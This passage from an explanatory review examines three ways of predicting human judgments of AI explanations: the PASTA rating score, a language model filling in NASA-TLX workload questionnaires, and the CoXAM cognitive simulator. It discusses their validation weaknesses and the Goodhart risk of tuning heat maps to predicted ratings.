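| Rank correlation, "easy to understand" | 0.25 | 0.72 |

If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.50 means the score puts two randomly chosen explanations in the right order about 67% of the time. One annotator would be right about 83% of the time, though this figure is inflated because each annotator's own answer presumably counts towards the most common answer. For ease of understanding, the score would be right about 58% of the time, which is not much better than guessing.

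Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the score on methods it had not been trained on, but they apparently counted the same method on two networks as two methods, so Grad-CAM on one network could be in the training data while Grad-CAM on another was in the test data. Several other methods are also closely related to Grad-CAM.

They also compared the score's ranking of three methods with an older benchmark's and called the two consistent. Both rank Guided Backpropagation worst, but the benchmark puts RISE ahead of Grad-CAM, while the PASTA score puts Grad-CAM very slightly ahead (3.15 against 3.11). The benchmark is also based on a model that imitates people, so the comparison did not test the score on new participants.

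### A language model that fills in the questionnaire

Kuo and colleagues gave each of 162 people from Prolific one of three tasks: writing an email based on an attachment, shopping on a mock website, or solving a mystery by asking a chatbot for clues. Everyone did an ordinary version, a more complex version and a badly presented version of their task. The badly presented website, for instance, showed an item's name only when the pointer was over its picture. None of the tasks involved explanations of an AI system's output.

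The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the same tasks. Its ratings were closest to people's when the team told it to answer as a human and had it do each task before rating it. The table shows the average of the six NASA-TLX ratings, recalculated from the published totals.

| Task | Rated by | Ordinary | More complex | Badly presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 48 | 53 | 51 |
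| Email | Model | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Website | People | 20 | 26 | 33 |
| Website | Model | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| Chatbot | People | 46 | 57 | 52 |
| Chatbot | Model | 17 | 23 | 22 |

The model correctly predicted that both changes would make every task more demanding. But it ranked them in the wrong order for the website, and its stated reasons never mentioned the hidden item names. Its ranking for email also differed from people's, but their ratings of the two harder versions were too close to tell apart. Comparing two explanation formats requires the same kind of ranking that the model got wrong for the website.

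The correlation between the model's ratings and people's was highest in the chatbot task, at .83. This figure is based on 54 pairs of averages that cover all six scales. People working at a screen usually rate physical demand low and mental demand higher, so a forecaster who knew only this could get a fairly high correlation without being able to tell a good design from a bad one.

The forecasts were also much too low for two of the tasks. Kuo and colleagues corrected them by fitting a straight line to people's ratings for each task, but they measured the improvement on the same ratings. A developer with a new task would have no human ratings to fit. She couldn't safely borrow a correction from another task either, because the model's forecast was 38 points too low for the ordinary email task but less than one point too low for the ordinary website.

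Simulated users also vary too little. Judging by the published standard errors, ratings of the ordinary email task had a standard deviation of about 23 points among people and less than 2 across runs of the model. Running a model 54 times is therefore not equivalent to recruiting 54 people, and a significance test on the results mainly shows that the model is consistent. For example, the model ranked the two website versions in the wrong order, and the difference was statistically significant.

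### Simulating how a person reasons

Rawshan and colleagues first had 24 students think aloud as they used two kinds of explanation, a weight for each feature or a decision tree. The team identified seven reasoning strategies. With weights, for example, some students did rough sums, while others only checked whether the important features were high or low. When students had to change an input to get a different output, some repeated a change they had made before.

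CoXAM simulates these strategies in three steps:

- It stores each weight or branch of the tree in memory. Items it has used often and recently are easier to recall, and it fails to recall items that fall below a threshold.
- It turns evidence into an answer. If two features contribute +5 and −4, the strength of the evidence is |5 − 4| / (5 + 4) = 0.11, so the answer is slow and close to a guess. If they contribute +5 and +4, the strength is 1, and the answer is faster and more reliable.
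- It chooses a strategy by weighing the chance of a correct answer against the time it takes: value = chance of being right − cost per second × seconds.

On wine data, simulated users took 9.1 seconds to follow the tree and 11.1 seconds to judge the weights by eye. If each second counts as much as one percentage point of accuracy, the tree is the better choice unless the weights are more than two points more accurate. Simulated users who had both explanations mostly chose the tree, even though it was slightly less accurate.

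The team compared CoXAM with 340 people from Prolific, who predicted a classifier's output for 40 wines or mushrooms and then tried to change its output for 40 more. People predicted 79% of the mushrooms correctly when a tree was on the screen, but only 64% when they had to remember it. When the explanation used weights instead of a tree, hiding it made no significant difference.

CoXAM reproduced this pattern. Across 12 combinations of data, explanation and visibility, its average accuracy was typically within 1.8 percentage points of people's for predictions and within 5.5 points for changing the output.

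But the team had adjusted three settings in CoXAM to fit each person's answers, then compared its accuracy with the same people's on the same tasks. The close match shows that CoXAM can describe answers already collected, but not that it can predict new ones.

The fitted model also describes groups better than individuals. Judging by the published likelihoods, it gave a probability of only about 60% to the prediction a person actually made, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Some answers are probably random, so no model could predict them all.

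CoXAM's advantage is that it suggests why an explanation fails. If people do badly because they can't remember a decision tree, a designer can keep it on the screen. But researchers still need to watch people to learn which strategies to simulate. CoXAM covers explanations that use weights and rules, and Rawshan and colleagues leave examples and curved relationships to future work.

### What a perfect predictor of preference would miss

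If a later version of the PASTA score predicted every rating exactly, it would also reproduce the weaknesses in people's preferences, including their tendency to favour explanations that match their own reasoning.

Suppose one network recognises aeroplanes by the wings and another by the sky, but both get the same heat map, which highlights the wings. The PASTA score depends only on the photograph, the map and the label, so it is the same for both networks, even though the map is wrong for the second. More training data can't solve this, because the annotators didn't know what the networks relied on.

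The PASTA ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation was correct. Kazmierczak and colleagues estimated correctness by hiding parts of each photograph. If a heat map is correct, hiding the parts it marks as important should change the network's output a lot, and hiding the rest should change it very little. The correlation between this measure and people's ratings of whether they could trust the explanation was between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on how the team hid the pixels. Such measures are imperfect, which could lower the correlation, but these figures give no reason to use ratings as a substitute for correctness.

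The other two approaches would also be limited by what they predict. A perfect workload forecast would rate an explanation with no information as low workload. A perfect version of CoXAM would be more useful because it would forecast people's predictions about the AI system, which researchers can check against the system itself. But people can predict a system well and still be wrong about how it works. Rawshan and colleagues left out self-reports such as perceived usefulness because earlier research had found that they often don't correlate with objective tests of understanding.

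### Tuning explanations to raise the score

Once a computer can predict ratings, developers can change an explanation method until the predicted ratings go up. Kazmierczak's team tried this with RISE, which covers random parts of a photograph and checks how strongly the network still favours the class. They weighted each random mask by

λ × PASTA score + (1 − λ) × network's score for the class.

At λ = 0, this is ordinary RISE. With some weight on the PASTA score, the heat maps in the team's examples looked slightly more precise. At λ = 1, the maps highlighted some areas without good reason and left out others. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that this setting ignores how the network behaves. They report no human ratings of the tuned maps.

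Even a moderate λ can do harm. Suppose, for example, that a network recognises an aeroplane by the sky, and a developer scores two possible heat maps from 0 to 1.

| Heat map | Correctness | Predicted rating | Combined score at λ = 0.3 | Combined score at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Aeroplane | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

The wrong map ranks above the correct one when λ is greater than about 0.54. As with preference surveys, the problem is worst when the network relies on something people wouldn't expect.

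Average correctness can easily hide this. If the network relies on the sky in 5% of photographs and tuning lowers correctness by 0.7 in each, the average falls by only 0.035. When Kazmierczak and colleagues picked the explanation with the highest PASTA score for each photograph, average correctness was slightly higher than across all methods (0.063 against 0.058). They conclude that developers can make explanations more appealing without making them less correct. That may be true on average, but they would need to look separately at photographs where the network relied on the background.

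Another risk is that tuning can produce heat maps unlike those from existing methods, on which the PASTA score was trained. The predicted ratings for such maps may be far too high. Rawshan and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own model, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target.

### Screening designs before a human study

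None of the three teams proposes eliminating human studies. The strongest argument for their tools is that a developer with 20 designs and money to test three has to drop 17, and most developers now do this by looking at the designs themselves. A score that orders two thirds of pairs correctly is a poor way to choose between the last two designs, but it can help remove the worst ones from a long list.

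Predicted answers can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. When Kazmierczak's team explained larger and larger versions of one network, the PASTA score fell for methods that draw on the network's internal activity, and the heat maps turned out to have stray spots in the background. Kuo's simulated users detected most of the changes that made tasks harder, and their comments could help a designer fix an interface before paying anyone to try it.

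The predictor may reject a good design before it reaches the human study. Developers can check for this by including one or two rejected designs in the study. If people do well with them, the predictor is removing the wrong designs.

### Testing the predictors on new methods and new people

The most convincing test of a predictor would be to publish its predictions before a human study begins. Researchers could then count how often it picked the better of two designs, and compare that with how often a simple rule did, such as always choosing the shorter explanation.

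To test predictions for new explanation methods, researchers should leave whole families of methods out of the training data. Training the PASTA score without the Grad-CAM family, for example, would show how well it works on unfamiliar methods. Researchers should also test on new networks, because FullGrad, another heat map method, got the highest average rating for matching people's own explanations on one network (3.50) and one of the lowest on another (2.28). They should first test Synthetic TLX on tasks that include explanations of an AI system, and fit any correction on different tasks. They could fit CoXAM's settings to answers about wine and then predict answers about mushrooms.

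New groups of people matter just as much. Another 600,000 ratings from the same 24 annotators would barely help predict how older people, people in other countries or radiologists would rate the same heat maps. Averages can also hide disagreement within a group. In Kuo's study, 11 of the 54 people who used the website agreed with the model's ordering of the two harder versions, so a forecast that is wrong on average may be right for some users.

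Developers who tune an explanation method to a predictor need to test it on people who did not provide the training data. They should measure how correct the explanations are and what people understand from them, since higher ratings alone would show only that the tuning worked.
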